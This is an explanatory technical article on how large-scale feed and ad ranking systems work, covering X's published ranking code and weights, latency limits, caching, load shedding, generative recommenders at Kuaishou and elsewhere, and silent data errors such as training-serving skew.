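# Safety and reliability of machine-learning feed ranking at billions of users

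## How a feed is ranked in under a second

A feed is the scrolling list of posts, videos and ads that a social network or video site shows its users. Early feeds mostly showed the newest items first. On most large services today, a machine-learning model selects and orders the items. Engineers fit the model to records of past behavior instead of writing its rules by hand. It makes a separate selection for each person within a fraction of a second, and does this for billions of people. Advertising systems select and order ads in a similar way, but also run an auction.

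Companies publish little about how their feeds work. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception. On January 20, 2026, it released code for "For You", its default feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A large update came on May 15, however, and a much larger one on August 13. With the published code, a reader can follow one request through most of the system.

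### From millions of posts to a few thousand

A model that predicts well what a given person will do with a given post needs too much computing power to run on every post on the network, so engineers arrange the work as a funnel. Retrieval picks hundreds or thousands of candidates (items that might appear in answer to this one request) out of millions, using a test that needs little computation. Early ranking narrows these down with a small model, and late ranking scores those that remain with a large one.

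When a user opens X, the request goes to a program called Home Mixer, which runs the steps in order. It first looks up which accounts the user follows, which words they have muted, and what they recently liked, replied to or shared. Inputs like these are called features. X's older system had hundreds of features, each designed by engineers. In the notes to its new code, X (2026) writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and that the model now determines relevance from the user's history of actions.

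Candidates then come from two main sources, Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows, with lookups that take less than a millisecond. Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts using a two-tower model. One half of the model turns the user's features and history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other half turns each post into a list of the same length. The servers multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. A high sum indicates a promising match. Because a post's list doesn't depend on who is looking, the servers can compute it in advance. When a request arrives, they only have to compute the user's list and run the search.

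Part of each embedding comes from an embedding table, a large lookup table with learned numbers in every row. The small model that X released in May has a million rows each for users, posts and authors, according to X's technical notes on *Phoenix*. X has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them would have to share a row. The model therefore gives each user two rows, chosen by two different hash functions (formulas that turn an ID into a row number), and two users seldom share both. The tables take up 1.4 gigabytes, while the neural network takes up 3 megabytes.

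Home Mixer queries its sources at the same time and has to wait for the slow ones, so engineers care less about the average response time than about P99 latency, the time within which 99 percent of requests are answered. If a feed request makes a dozen calls to other machines, and each call independently has a 1 percent chance of being slow, about 11 percent of feed requests will include at least one slow call (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

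Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, and posts the user has already seen. The remaining posts go straight to the large model. X describes no separate early-ranking model in its notes.

### What the model predicts

That model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. In the published version, the ranking model takes as input embeddings for the user, the posts and authors in the user's history, the actions the user took, and the candidates, rather than the text of posts as a chatbot would. A separate service, Grox, handles the content of posts, for example to detect spam.

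For each candidate post, the model predicts how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions, such as liking or replying. It learns from labels, which record whether users took those actions on posts they were shown. X trains the model continuously on new data and saves copies, called snapshots, that engineers can deploy. The May release includes a snapshot of a smaller model than the one X runs.

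Sources differ on how many actions the model predicts. X's overview lists 15, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The *Phoenix* notes give 19 action types, which fits the 18 probabilities and one continuous measure that *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* counted in the January code. By August the number had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the code. The newer predictions are often more specific, such as copying the link or sharing the post in a private message.

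A transformer uses attention, which lets the calculation for each element of its input draw on the other elements. X's engineers restrict this so that each candidate post can draw on the user and the user's history, but not on other candidates. A post therefore gets the same predictions whichever other posts are in its batch.

This makes scores consistent and reusable. X's servers store up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 are still available, the servers can skip retrieval and the model, which is why a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed. The drawback is that the scores don't account for repetition among candidates, such as five posts that make the same joke, so other code has to handle it afterwards.

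### The value function

At this point each candidate has dozens of predictions attached, and a feed needs a single order. The value function provides it:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

For example, the model might predict that a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01, while the probabilities for post B are 0.06 and 0.03. If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A goes first. If the weight of a reply is raised to 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.21, so B goes first, although the posts, the user and the model haven't changed. With the weight of a like at 1, B goes first whenever the weight of a reply is above 2.

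X kept its weights secret in January and published them in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The reply weight increases by 15 for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other. The table applies these weights to the same two posts, leaving out the other actions.

| Weight of like, reply | Post A | Post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
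| 1 and 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | A |
| 1 and 5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | B |
| 0.5 and 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.18 | B |
| 0.5 and 20 (X, both authors mutual follows) | 0.25 | 0.63 | B |

Some weights are negative. A report has a weight of −234, which multiplies the predicted chance that this particular user will report the post. The formula contains no counts of likes or reports, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as many people concluded after the August release by dividing 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like. Reports are so rare that the term needs a huge weight to matter. If a user had a 5 percent chance of liking a typical post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the like term would add 0.025 to the score and the report term would subtract about 0.002. But a small rise in the predicted chance of a report has a large effect on the score. At X's weights, a chance of about 1 in 2,900 is enough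 to lower post B's score to that of post A.

A weight is partly a technical correction for how common an action is, but it also reflects people's decision about what the feed is for. Somebody at X chose to favor conversation between people who follow each other, and set the bonus at 15 rather than 3. An earlier version of the system had a weight of roughly −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the author then engages with, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted, in discussing the company's first code release in 2023, that platforms tend to adjust such weights often, so any published list will probably be out of date soon.

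Companies usually decide whether to adopt a change by running an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the new ranking or the old one and compare what the two groups do. X's code contains a related tool that sorts each pair of post and viewer into one of 100 fixed buckets. Engineers can then withhold a chosen percentage of pairs, set to zero by default, and see what difference those posts would have made. Engineers can use experiments like these to find which weights produce more replies or more time in the app, but not to determine whether more replies are a good goal.

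### From the score to the screen

The August code applies five adjustments after the weighted sum. People set all five by hand, which is somewhat at odds with X's statement that it has removed "most heuristics" from the system.

- A post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones gets a score just above zero, below every other post.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the 15th or 16th place, so that new authors get some chance of an audience.
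- Repeated posts by one author lose value. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent, and so on down toward a floor of 25 percent. The published figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by that author already ranked higher.
- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
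- Near the top of the list, a last step lowers the chances of posts that closely resemble each other.

These multipliers can reverse the order that the weights produced. Suppose post B comes from a stranger and is that author's second post in the list. Its score drops from 0.18 to 0.18 × 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.084, so post A, with 0.10, ranks above it again. The adjustments also make a post's final place depend on the other candidates, even though the model's predictions for it do not.

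Home Mixer then keeps the best 50 posts and sends them through a second set of filters for problems such as deleted posts, spam and violence. These filters can let a post through, cover it with a warning, or drop it. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow face 26 additional checks, because a filter tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and a user loses less when it wrongly hides a stranger's post than when it hides one from an account they chose to follow. As a result, a post can be shown to its author's followers but not to anyone else.

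The feed shows 35 posts, and the other 15 are spares to replace any that the filters remove. Finally, the server inserts ads, and it may move ordinary posts so that no ad appears next to something the advertiser would object to. As a result, the order on the screen differs slightly from the order that the ranking produced.

### What X published and what it held back

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who called the code in the January release "redacted" and said it gave only a pretense of transparency. X had left out the weights, "for security reasons", as well as the training data and the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking, could not reproduce the feed because he had the code that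 runs the model but not the model itself.

The later releases partly address this. In May, X added its small trained model and a sample of about 537,000 sports posts, and anyone can now run retrieval and ranking on them from start to finish. In August, X added the weights and much of the filtering code, which made the full release 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The report also describes a new settings page in the app where frequent posters can check whether X has labeled their account or posts.

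X still has not released the parameters of the full-size Phoenix model, the instructions given to the Grox classifiers, the ad auction, or several of the cutoffs at which a safety rule takes effect, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code. X also has yet to show that its servers run the code it published. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk said in July that outside reviewers would be invited to check this once the company had finished a security review.

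A deeper objection would apply even if X published everything. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code had favored Musk's posts in lines that a person could read. In the new system, any such preference would sit inside the trained model, among millions of numbers. Wiedemann also says the model has learned to favor right-wing and angry content, but the January code could neither confirm nor refute that claim about the live system. His point about hidden preferences seems right, though, and Thickstun makes it too, adding that X's own engineers can no longer see the reasons for the model's rankings either.

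In the worked example, anyone can now use the August weights to calculate that post B scores 0.18, but nobody outside X can find out why the model estimated B's chance of a reply at 0.03, or which users' behavior it learned that estimate from.

### Three kinds of failure

A system like this can fail in three quite different ways.

When a server crashes or a call takes too long, a feed-ranking system can fail to return any posts, leaving the user with an error or an empty screen. Engineers guard against this with a fallback, a simpler or cached source of results used when the main model is slow or down. Smaller failures are easy to miss. For example, X's filters drop any post whose basic data did not load in time and any reply whose parent post did not load, so a fault in one data store can remove posts from the feed without any error message.

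The model can make a wrong prediction. Suppose the true chance of a reply to post B is 0.01, but a damaged feature makes the model predict 0.03. With weights of 1 and 5, B scores 0.21 instead of 0.11 and wrongly ranks above A, which scores 0.15. The ratio of predicted to observed rates is the model's calibration, and for replies to B it is 3 instead of 1. The feed still arrives on time and looks normal, so users can't tell that anything is wrong, and the company will find out only if someone compares predictions with outcomes.

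The prediction can also be correct and the result still bad, for the user or for other people. Post B may draw three replies for every hundred views because it makes people furious. The model has learned its labels well and the value function has applied its weights, but the feed fills with posts that people answer and wish they hadn't seen. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a paper on X's feed with a similar conclusion. Faster servers don't fix this problem, and a more accurate model may well make it worse. Fixing it requires changing what the system optimizes for, by altering the weights, predicting something other than engagement, or imposing a demotion, which is a deliberate cut to the score of a harmful post.

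## Fitting large models into the latency limit

Larger models usually predict better, but they take longer to run, and even a perfect ranking fails if the feed arrives late. Users are no more willing to wait than they were ten years ago. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) reports that services feel fluid if they respond within about 100 milliseconds, so a ranking system has roughly that long to find, score and filter its candidates.

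### Why the slowest calls govern the whole

With a dozen calls to other machines, as in the earlier example, about 11 percent of requests get at least one slow answer. Large services often spread a single search over far more machines. Dean and Barroso describe a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second 1 percent of the time. If a request must wait for 100 such servers working in parallel, the chance that all of them are quick is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of requests take at least a second. Even if each server is slow only once in 10,000 calls, almost one request in five is slow when it has to wait for 2,000 of them.

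The calculation assumes that servers are slow independently of each other, which isn't quite true, but measurements from a Google service show the same pattern. The P99 latency of a single randomly chosen server was 10 milliseconds. The P99 latency was 140 milliseconds for all the servers to answer and 70 milliseconds for the fastest 95 percent, so waiting for the last 5 percent accounted for half of the P99 latency.

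One remedy is the hedged request. If a machine hasn't responded after a short delay, the system sends a copy of the request to another machine with the same data and uses whichever response arrives first. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2 percent more requests. Hedging works when the cause of the delay is local to one machine, but if a traffic surge has slowed every machine, the copies add to the traffic.

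The system can also respond without waiting for the last few servers to answer. Google's search engine occasionally does this, since any one server holds the best result for fewer than one query in 1,000. Missing answers probably matter less in a feed, because users don't know which posts they would otherwise have seen. But this applies only to calls that supply candidate posts, because a system that skips the call for a user's blocked accounts will show posts from those accounts.

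### Dividing the time

Engineers give each stage of the funnel its own time limit. If the whole request has 100 milliseconds, the feature lookup might get 10, retrieval 20, early ranking 10, late ranking 40, and the filters and final ordering 10, which leaves 10 to spare. The stages run one after another, so their times add up, but retrieval sources run in parallel and can share the same 20 milliseconds.

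Those figures are invented, because companies publish limits for single stages but seldom how the total is divided among them. *DIRECTOR* (2026) reports that the reranking stage, which arranges the finalists into a list, handles about 20,000 requests per second on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, with a P99 latency below 30 milliseconds. *HMAF* (2026) reports that in the advertising system of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, early ranking takes less than 5 milliseconds per ad and a later model takes up to 50 milliseconds per page view.

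Latency limits on individual stages don't guarantee the total latency. If each of five stages independently meets its limit in 99 percent of requests, all five do so in only about 95 percent. Time saved in one stage can make up for an overrun in another, so engineers have to measure the latency of the whole request as well as that of each stage.

A time limit also restricts how many candidates a stage can handle. If a model needs twice as much computation per candidate, the same machines can score only about half as many in the same time, so a service has to choose between a better model and more candidates. It also matters how the service divides its allowance among sources of candidates. *CORAL* (2026) describes a video service that used an AI agent to redistribute its retrieval allowance among these sources. In an experiment on millions of users, total watch time rose by 0.15 percent and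 the number of viewing sessions by 0.16 percent, at no extra serving cost.

### A trillion parameters in about 100 milliseconds

In March 2026, Meta described how it serves its Adaptive Ranking Model, which ranks ads on Instagram, not the posts in the feed. The model has on the order of a trillion parameters (learned numbers) and does about 10 billion arithmetic operations per token, which Meta compares to top language models. It must respond in about 100 milliseconds, while a chatbot can take seconds.

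Most parameters in models of this kind are in embedding tables, and one request reads only a tiny share of the rows. Meta's engineers therefore had to deal with tables that mainly need a lot of memory, as well as layers that need a lot of computation to combine the rows.

They began by removing repeated work. A traditional ranking model processes every pair of user and ad separately, so with 500 candidates it reads the same user's history 500 times. The new model processes the user's signals once per request and shares the result with all candidates inside the GPU. If U is the cost of processing the user, C the cost of processing one candidate and N the number of candidates, the total changes as follows:

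old cost = N × (U + C)

new cost = U + N × C

With U = 50, C = 1 and N = 500, the computation falls from 25,500 units to 550. Meta calls this a change from linear to "sub-linear" computation, though in this simple formula it still grows linearly with the number of candidates, but far less steeply. The saving is large when most of the work concerns only the user, which is why Meta can now feed in much longer histories. Work that compares the user with one particular ad still has to happen once per ad.

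The engineers also reduced the precision of the arithmetic. Computers usually store a model's numbers in 16 or 32 bits. The FP8 format uses 8 bits, which cuts the memory needed by at least half, and recent GPUs calculate faster with it. But it rounds numbers coarsely. Its most common variant has only eight values from 1 up to just below 2 (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on). Some layers of a model tolerate this rounding and others don't, so Meta tests the layers after training and uses FP8 only where the loss is small. Meta reports a negligible effect on the quality of the recommendations.

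Memory is another constraint, since a trillion parameters take up a terabyte even at one byte each, more than any single GPU can hold. Meta splits the embedding tables into segments and spreads them over several GPUs, which exchange the rows that a request needs. Each request must again wait for the slowest part, but Meta reports that the split version performs as well as one on a single GPU. Meta also saves memory by deleting unused rows and letting several features share a table. It sizes each table to fit its feature, because a table that is too small forces many IDs to share a row and one that is too large encourages the model to memorize its training data.

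Other changes keep the GPUs from idling. Meta moved feature preparation from CPUs to GPUs and merged thousands of small operations into a few large ones. The GPUs now run the model's arithmetic at 35 percent of their theoretical peak speed.

Finally, a server can't answer requests until it has loaded the model. Meta downloads the model in several parallel streams and uses remote caching, which brings loading time to under 10 minutes. For a one-terabyte model, that requires at least 1.7 gigabytes per second. Meta also adds servers automatically when the GPUs get busy. But if traffic doubles within a minute, new servers that need several more minutes to load the model won't be ready in time, and the existing ones have to handle the extra traffic.

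Since the launch on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, Meta reports 3 percent more ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) and a 5 percent higher click-through rate among targeted users. The post gives the latency only as an order of magnitude, with no P99, and does not separate the benefit of the model's size from that of the longer histories. Feeds may not see similar gains, but the engineering should carry over because a feed model also scores many candidates for one user.

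### Models that generate identifiers

Meta's model still scores candidates that earlier stages supply. Generative recommenders instead produce the identifiers of items to show, one token at a time, as a chatbot produces words. Each item has a Semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens derived from its content. The early tokens stand for broad groups, such as cooking videos, and later ones narrow these down. The system uses beam search to get many items at once, extending hundreds of partial identifiers in parallel and keeping the most likely ones after each token.

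Kuaishou has put such a model, OneRec, into its main feeds. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions with the older multi-stage system. The generative model alone roughly matched the older system, raising time spent in the app by 0.01 percent, well below the 0.1 percent that Kuaishou considers significant. With a scoring step restored, in which a second model selects among the generated videos, the gain was 0.54 percent in the main app and 1.24 percent in the Lite version.

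Generation is harder to speed up than scoring. A GPU can score 1,000 candidates at once, but each token of an identifier depends on the ones before it, so the tokens have to be generated one after another. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes the software that runs these models at Kuaishou. The company first tried to adapt software for serving language models, but found that this took more work than writing its own. Picking the next token is a minor task in a chatbot, but at one step in Kuaishou's system, each of 512 partial identifiers has 8,192 possible continuations, so the server has to pick the best 512 out of 4.2 million. RecoGEM first keeps the best 512 continuations of each partial identifier and then compares only those. The result is exact, because a continuation that ranks below 512 others of the same partial identifier can't be among the best 512 overall.

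RecoGEM's servers have together handled a peak of 60,000 requests per second with a P99 latency below 80 milliseconds. In a separate test of a single serving instance, a model with 0.2 billion parameters had a P99 of 31 milliseconds at about 1,050 requests per second. A model with 4 billion parameters, twenty times as many, had a P99 of 62 milliseconds and handled half as many requests per second. The two models also differ slightly in design, so size may not account for the whole difference.

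Model updates also increased latency. Kuaishou refreshes its models all day, at up to 107 updates a minute across the cluster. Its earlier method rebuilt the full program that runs the model and pushed it to servers while they were answering requests, and P99 latency reached two to three times its normal level during each update. If the normal level is 60 milliseconds, that means 120 to 180, above Kuaishou's target of 100.

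RecoGEM prepares the new version beside the old one and checks that the two are compatible. It then briefly holds new requests, lets those in progress finish on the old version, and switches to the new one. This eliminated the spikes and also ensures that each request uses only one version. An update can change the meaning of tokens, so a sequence begun under the old vocabulary and finished under the new one could identify the wrong video. The compatibility check covers whether the new version will run properly, and snapshot validation covers the quality of its predictions.

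Models that generate identifiers can also return items that don't exist, an error that scoring models can't make because they only rank existing posts. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) studies a search engine that Uber Eats is building, in which a model generates a whole page of restaurants and dishes. Only about one in 10 billion possible identifiers belongs to a real store or dish. When the researchers removed the check against the catalog, the pages still looked correct, with all twenty store slots filled, but none of the stores existed.

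An identifier can also be real but unsuitable, such as one for a restaurant that doesn't deliver to the user's address. The usual solution is a trie, a tree of all permitted identifiers, which the system consults at every token to block continuations that match none of them. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Heldt and colleagues at YouTube (2026) found that a version running on ordinary processors doubled the time the model needed. They rewrote the tree as a table that suits AI chips, and the check now adds 0.25 percent to the model's time. In one use, the check limits the model to 20 million recent videos.

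Uber's rules take longer to enforce because the permitted set depends on the user's location and shrinks with every store already on the page. At light load, each token took about five times as long with a direct implementation; with the best one, it took 1.7 times as long. The best version walks the tree on the CPU, the approach that YouTube rejected. This works for Uber because the CPU does it while the GPU is busy with the model.

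A trie can't distinguish two items that share an identifier, so the system needs another way to tell them apart. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, measured a collision rate of 85 percent for Kuaishou's ads with a standard method. They brought it down to 18 percent, partly by deriving the last token from data such as the advertiser's account instead of the ad's content.

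Beam search can also discard a good item early. If the model gives the item's first token a low probability, the search drops it before reaching the tokens that would have shown how well it fits. Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, tested TIGER, an early generative recommender, on items that users went on to choose and that looked plausible before the identifier search began. Only 29.9 percent of these items remained in the search through the last token.

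*Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) explains that new items are at particular risk because the model has seldom or never produced the sequences that lead to them. Xue and colleagues see an advantage for new ads because their system can give each one an identifier within seconds. Both can be right, since an item can be available immediately and still be hard for the model to reach.

### Caching and stale results

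The way to use a large model with the least compute is to run it less often and reuse its results. X keeps scored posts for 180 seconds, and Kuaishou's ad system reuses its results for about a minute. A person's interests and the available items hardly change over such short periods.

Some services keep results much longer. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, measured in May 2026 how much this reduces prediction accuracy at Netflix. Using past viewing records, they had the model make predictions from the data available at one moment, then compared those predictions with what users watched later. They scored the predictions by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right title, so a title in first place counts 1 and one in fourth place counts 0.25.

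| Type of prediction | Loss of accuracy from stale results |
|---|---|
| Long-term taste | at most 4% in the measured range |
| Short-term viewing | 31% after 24 hours, 41% after 48 hours |
| Viewing driven by timing or availability | 18% after 48 hours |

A service can therefore store a summary of someone's general taste for a day or two with little harm, but not a guess at what they want to watch next. One reason is that when the model correctly predicts that a user will watch the next episode, the cached list still recommends that episode after they have watched it.

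Xu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training the model to predict several future choices instead of only the next one. With results 48 hours old, accuracy rose by 22 to 28 percent, depending on the task. But when the model ran live, this training made predictions worse for two of the three tasks, so engineers need to know how old the results will be before they train. These figures come from replayed records of titles on Netflix. In a feed, where most posts stay interesting for only hours, day-old results would probably do worse.

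Caching saves computation, but it often does little for the slowest requests. If 90 percent of requests can use a stored result, the model still has to run for the other 10 percent, and P99 latency depends on them. The server must also recheck a cached list before sending it, because someone may have deleted a post or blocked its author in the meantime.

### When too many requests arrive

Suppose a group of servers can handle 1,000 requests per second and 1,200 arrive. The backlog grows by 200 requests every second. After half a second, 100 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 100 milliseconds before the servers start on it. From then on every answer is late, even though the servers are working at full capacity and the overload is only 20 percent.

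Load shedding prevents this by rejecting some requests on arrival. If the servers reject 200 requests per second, they can answer the other 1,000 in time. It makes sense to first reject requests that nobody is waiting for, such as those that load a feed in advance for someone who hasn't opened it.

The system can give users whose requests it rejects a feed that takes less computation, instead of an error. It can score fewer candidates, switch to a smaller model, show a cached feed, or fall back on a list of popular posts. Such a list is the same for everyone in a country or language, so each server can keep it in memory and show it even when user data is unavailable. The list still has to pass the safety filters. The fallback also needs enough capacity of its own, because a failure of the main model can send it all the traffic within seconds.

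In live tests on Kuaishou's ads, Xue and colleagues found that their largest model earned 4.43 percent more revenue than the older system, and one about a tenth of its size earned 2.13 percent more. Narrowing the beam search from 1,024 partial identifiers to 128 reduced the gain from 4.21 to 2.33 percent. On these figures, either of these milder steps loses about 2 percent of revenue, while a request that fails earns nothing, so it seems clearly better to give everyone a slightly worse result than to give some people none. When traffic is low, Kuaishou instead widens the search by 60 percent.

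Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. Take the same servers, with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second and a normal load of 600. If a short surge makes all requests time out and each phone tries up to three times, the normal 600 requests become 1,800 attempts per second. That is almost twice what the servers can handle, so requests keep timing out and phones keep retrying even after the surge has passed. Engineers call this a metastable failure. To end it, they have to block traffic until the queues are empty or limit the retries. If retries are capped at 10 percent of normal traffic, the servers get at most 660 attempts per second and recover by themselves. Longer, randomly varied pauses between attempts also help, because they keep phones from retrying at the same time.

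### Spending computation where it pays

Engineers at many companies traditionally planned such cuts in advance and made them by hand, applying the same cuts to every request. *DCAF* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with an automatic method for ads on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The method sets how many ads the large ranking model should score for each request.

The problem is to get as much revenue as possible from a fixed amount of computation. DCAF puts a price on computation, written λ. For each request, a small model estimates the revenue Q from scoring a given number of ads q, and the system picks the number with the highest value of

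Q − λ × q

Suppose that scoring 100, 200 or 300 ads brings in 10, 15 or 18 cents from a frequent shopper and 4, 4.5 or 4.75 cents from a casual visitor. The table compares equal treatment with two prices.

| Rule | Ads scored for shopper | Ads scored for visitor | Total ads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 200 | 200 | 400 | 19.5 cents |
| λ = 0.01 cents per ad | 300 | 100 | 400 | 22 cents |
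| λ = 0.035 cents per ad | 200 | 100 | 300 | 19 cents |

At the lower price, the system brings in more money than equal treatment did with the same amount of computation, and at the higher price it brings in almost as much with three quarters of the computation. The system sets the price by trying values on recent requests until the total computation fits the capacity, and raises it when traffic rises.

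Tests on Taobao gave similar kinds of results. In a May 2020 test, DCAF raised revenue per thousand ad views by 0.42 percent with the same amount of computation. When configured to keep revenue steady, it scored 25 percent fewer ads and used 20 percent less GPU capacity. A separate control caps the number of ads per request and lowers the cap when response times or failures increase. When engineers suddenly increased traffic eightfold, this control kept the failure rate low, while the old system failed to answer some requests.

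DCAF controls a single stage and reacts only after load has changed. *MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor at the Chinese retailer JD.com that coordinates retrieval, early ranking and late ranking, and forecasts the load a few steps ahead. In a four-week test on JD.com's ads, DCAF raised revenue by 3.67 percent over fixed rules using the same computing resources, an older method that coordinates the stages raised it by 12.16 percent, and MaRCA raised it by 16.67 percent. A version of MaRCA without forecasts reached 14.93 percent, so forecasting accounts for less than 2 percentage points of the gain. Forecasting matters more for stability, as it cut the average excess over the computing budget from 2.91 to 0.64 percent in offline tests.

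Both methods value a request by its advertising revenue. A feed would need another measure, probably predicted engagement, and people who rarely use the app would then get the least computation. DCAF's developers warned that their method might discriminate among users, and that learning from its own results could make this worse. There is some evidence that the worry applies to feeds. The video service in *CORAL* had tended to underserve new users it knew little about, because it had tuned its retrieval to very active ones. When it gave the new users their own allocation, their viewing sessions rose by 0.23 percent.

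## Silent errors in features, labels and hardware

A service can answer every request on time and still rank posts badly because the data behind the ranking is wrong. For example, a damaged feature made the model predict a 0.03 chance of a reply to post B instead of 0.01. In a 2024 post about its advertising system, Meta argues that a recommender that is always available but predicts inaccurately should count as unreliable.

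### Missing, stale and changed features

A feature usually passes through several systems before it reaches the model. The phone records an action, a data stream carries it to a data center, a program turns it into a count or an embedding, and a store keeps the result until a request needs it. Any of these steps can go wrong while the later ones keep running.

When a value is missing, the software often fills in a default such as zero. Suppose a feature gives the number of days since the user last replied to an author. If the lookup fails and returns zero, the model receives the value for someone who replied today and will probably predict another reply.

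Stale values are hard to spot because they were once correct. Suppose a feature counts the days since a user's last reply, and the program that updates it stops on Monday. A user who last replied on Sunday still has a value of 1 on Thursday, when it should be 4. A value's meaning can also change. If another team starts recording watch time in milliseconds instead of seconds, a 12-second view becomes 12,000, a value that never appeared in the model's training data for a short video.

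*Achieving ML Reliability At Scale*, a talk by Singh and Gupta about Meta's ads, describes two typical feature failures. Coverage, the share of requests for which the feature has a value, can drop, or the distribution of the values can shift. The damage depends on how heavily the model relies on the feature, which is hard to know in advance. Meta warns that even small changes in the input can have large and unpredictable effects on predictions.

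### Training-serving skew

A feature can be correct and still mislead the model if the version in the training data differs from the one in live requests. Engineers call this training-serving skew. It sometimes happens because separate programs compute the feature for training and for live requests. If the training program computes the hour of the day in Greenwich time and the live program uses the user's local time, the model applies what it learned about 8 p.m. Greenwich time to 8 p.m. local time, even though neither program has a bug.

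Late data also causes skew, even when the code is identical. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that stores user histories for ByteDance's apps, including TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. According to the paper, ByteDance's models often improve significantly in offline tests but then make results worse in A/B tests, and mismatched histories are a main reason.

When a user watches a long video and then refreshes the feed, the record of that viewing may take minutes or hours to arrive, so the model ranks the new posts without it. Later, a program builds a training example from the same refresh by looking up everything the user did beforehand. By then the record has arrived, so the example includes the user's latest interest, which is often the best clue to what they will do next.

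A model trained on such examples learns to rely on the latest actions. It does well in offline tests because the test examples come from the same completed histories. In live use, some of the latest actions are missing, and the model can do worse than an older one that relied on them less. This problem could now hurt ByteDance more than it used to, because the histories its models use grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025.

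The simplest remedy is to save the model's complete input each time it makes predictions and train on that copy. The training inputs then exactly match what the model received, but they take up enormous storage because two requests a minute apart contain almost the same history, and the service saves it twice. In one of ByteDance's calculations, the average history contains 2,950 actions, so twenty requests produce 59,000 saved records.

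ByteDance instead saves only the recent part of the history, such as the last day, and a note of which older records the request could use. In the same calculation, the recent part averaged 196 actions, or 6.6 percent of the history, so twenty requests produce about 3,900 records. To build a training example, a program takes the older part from a shared archive and joins it to the recent part.

Joining them by time alone brings the problem back. Zhu and colleagues give an example with nine actions, at times 0 to 8. A request is for all actions from time 2 to time 8, but a network delay has held up actions 4 and 5.

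| Time of action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Live history | | | yes | yes | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Rebuilt by time | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rebuilt by time and arrival | | | yes | yes | | | yes | yes | yes |

The service saves actions 6, 7 and 8. A program that fills in the rest by time adds actions 2 to 5, including 4 and 5, which were missing from the live request. ByteDance therefore numbers all actions in order of arrival and saves the highest number available to the request, which is 7 here. Actions 4 and 5 have arrival numbers 8 and 9, so the program leaves them out. The archive also has to keep old values. If a record first gave a watch time of 2 and later 5, a training example from between the two updates needs the 2.

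In a two-hour comparison in production, 97 to 100 percent of the rebuilt histories matched the live ones when ByteDance used arrival numbers, compared with 16 to 25 percent when it used time alone. One wrong action makes a whole history count as a mismatch, so the low figure doesn't mean that most of the training data was badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much the closer match improved recommendations. Full logging is simpler and still works if the archive loses data, so it is probably the better choice for a service with short histories.

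### Outcomes that arrive late

Labels can also arrive late. A like often comes within seconds, but a reply may take an hour, and someone who clicks on an ad may buy the product days later. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting choice between using fresh but incomplete labels and waiting for complete but stale ones. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the ad model could be very damaging.

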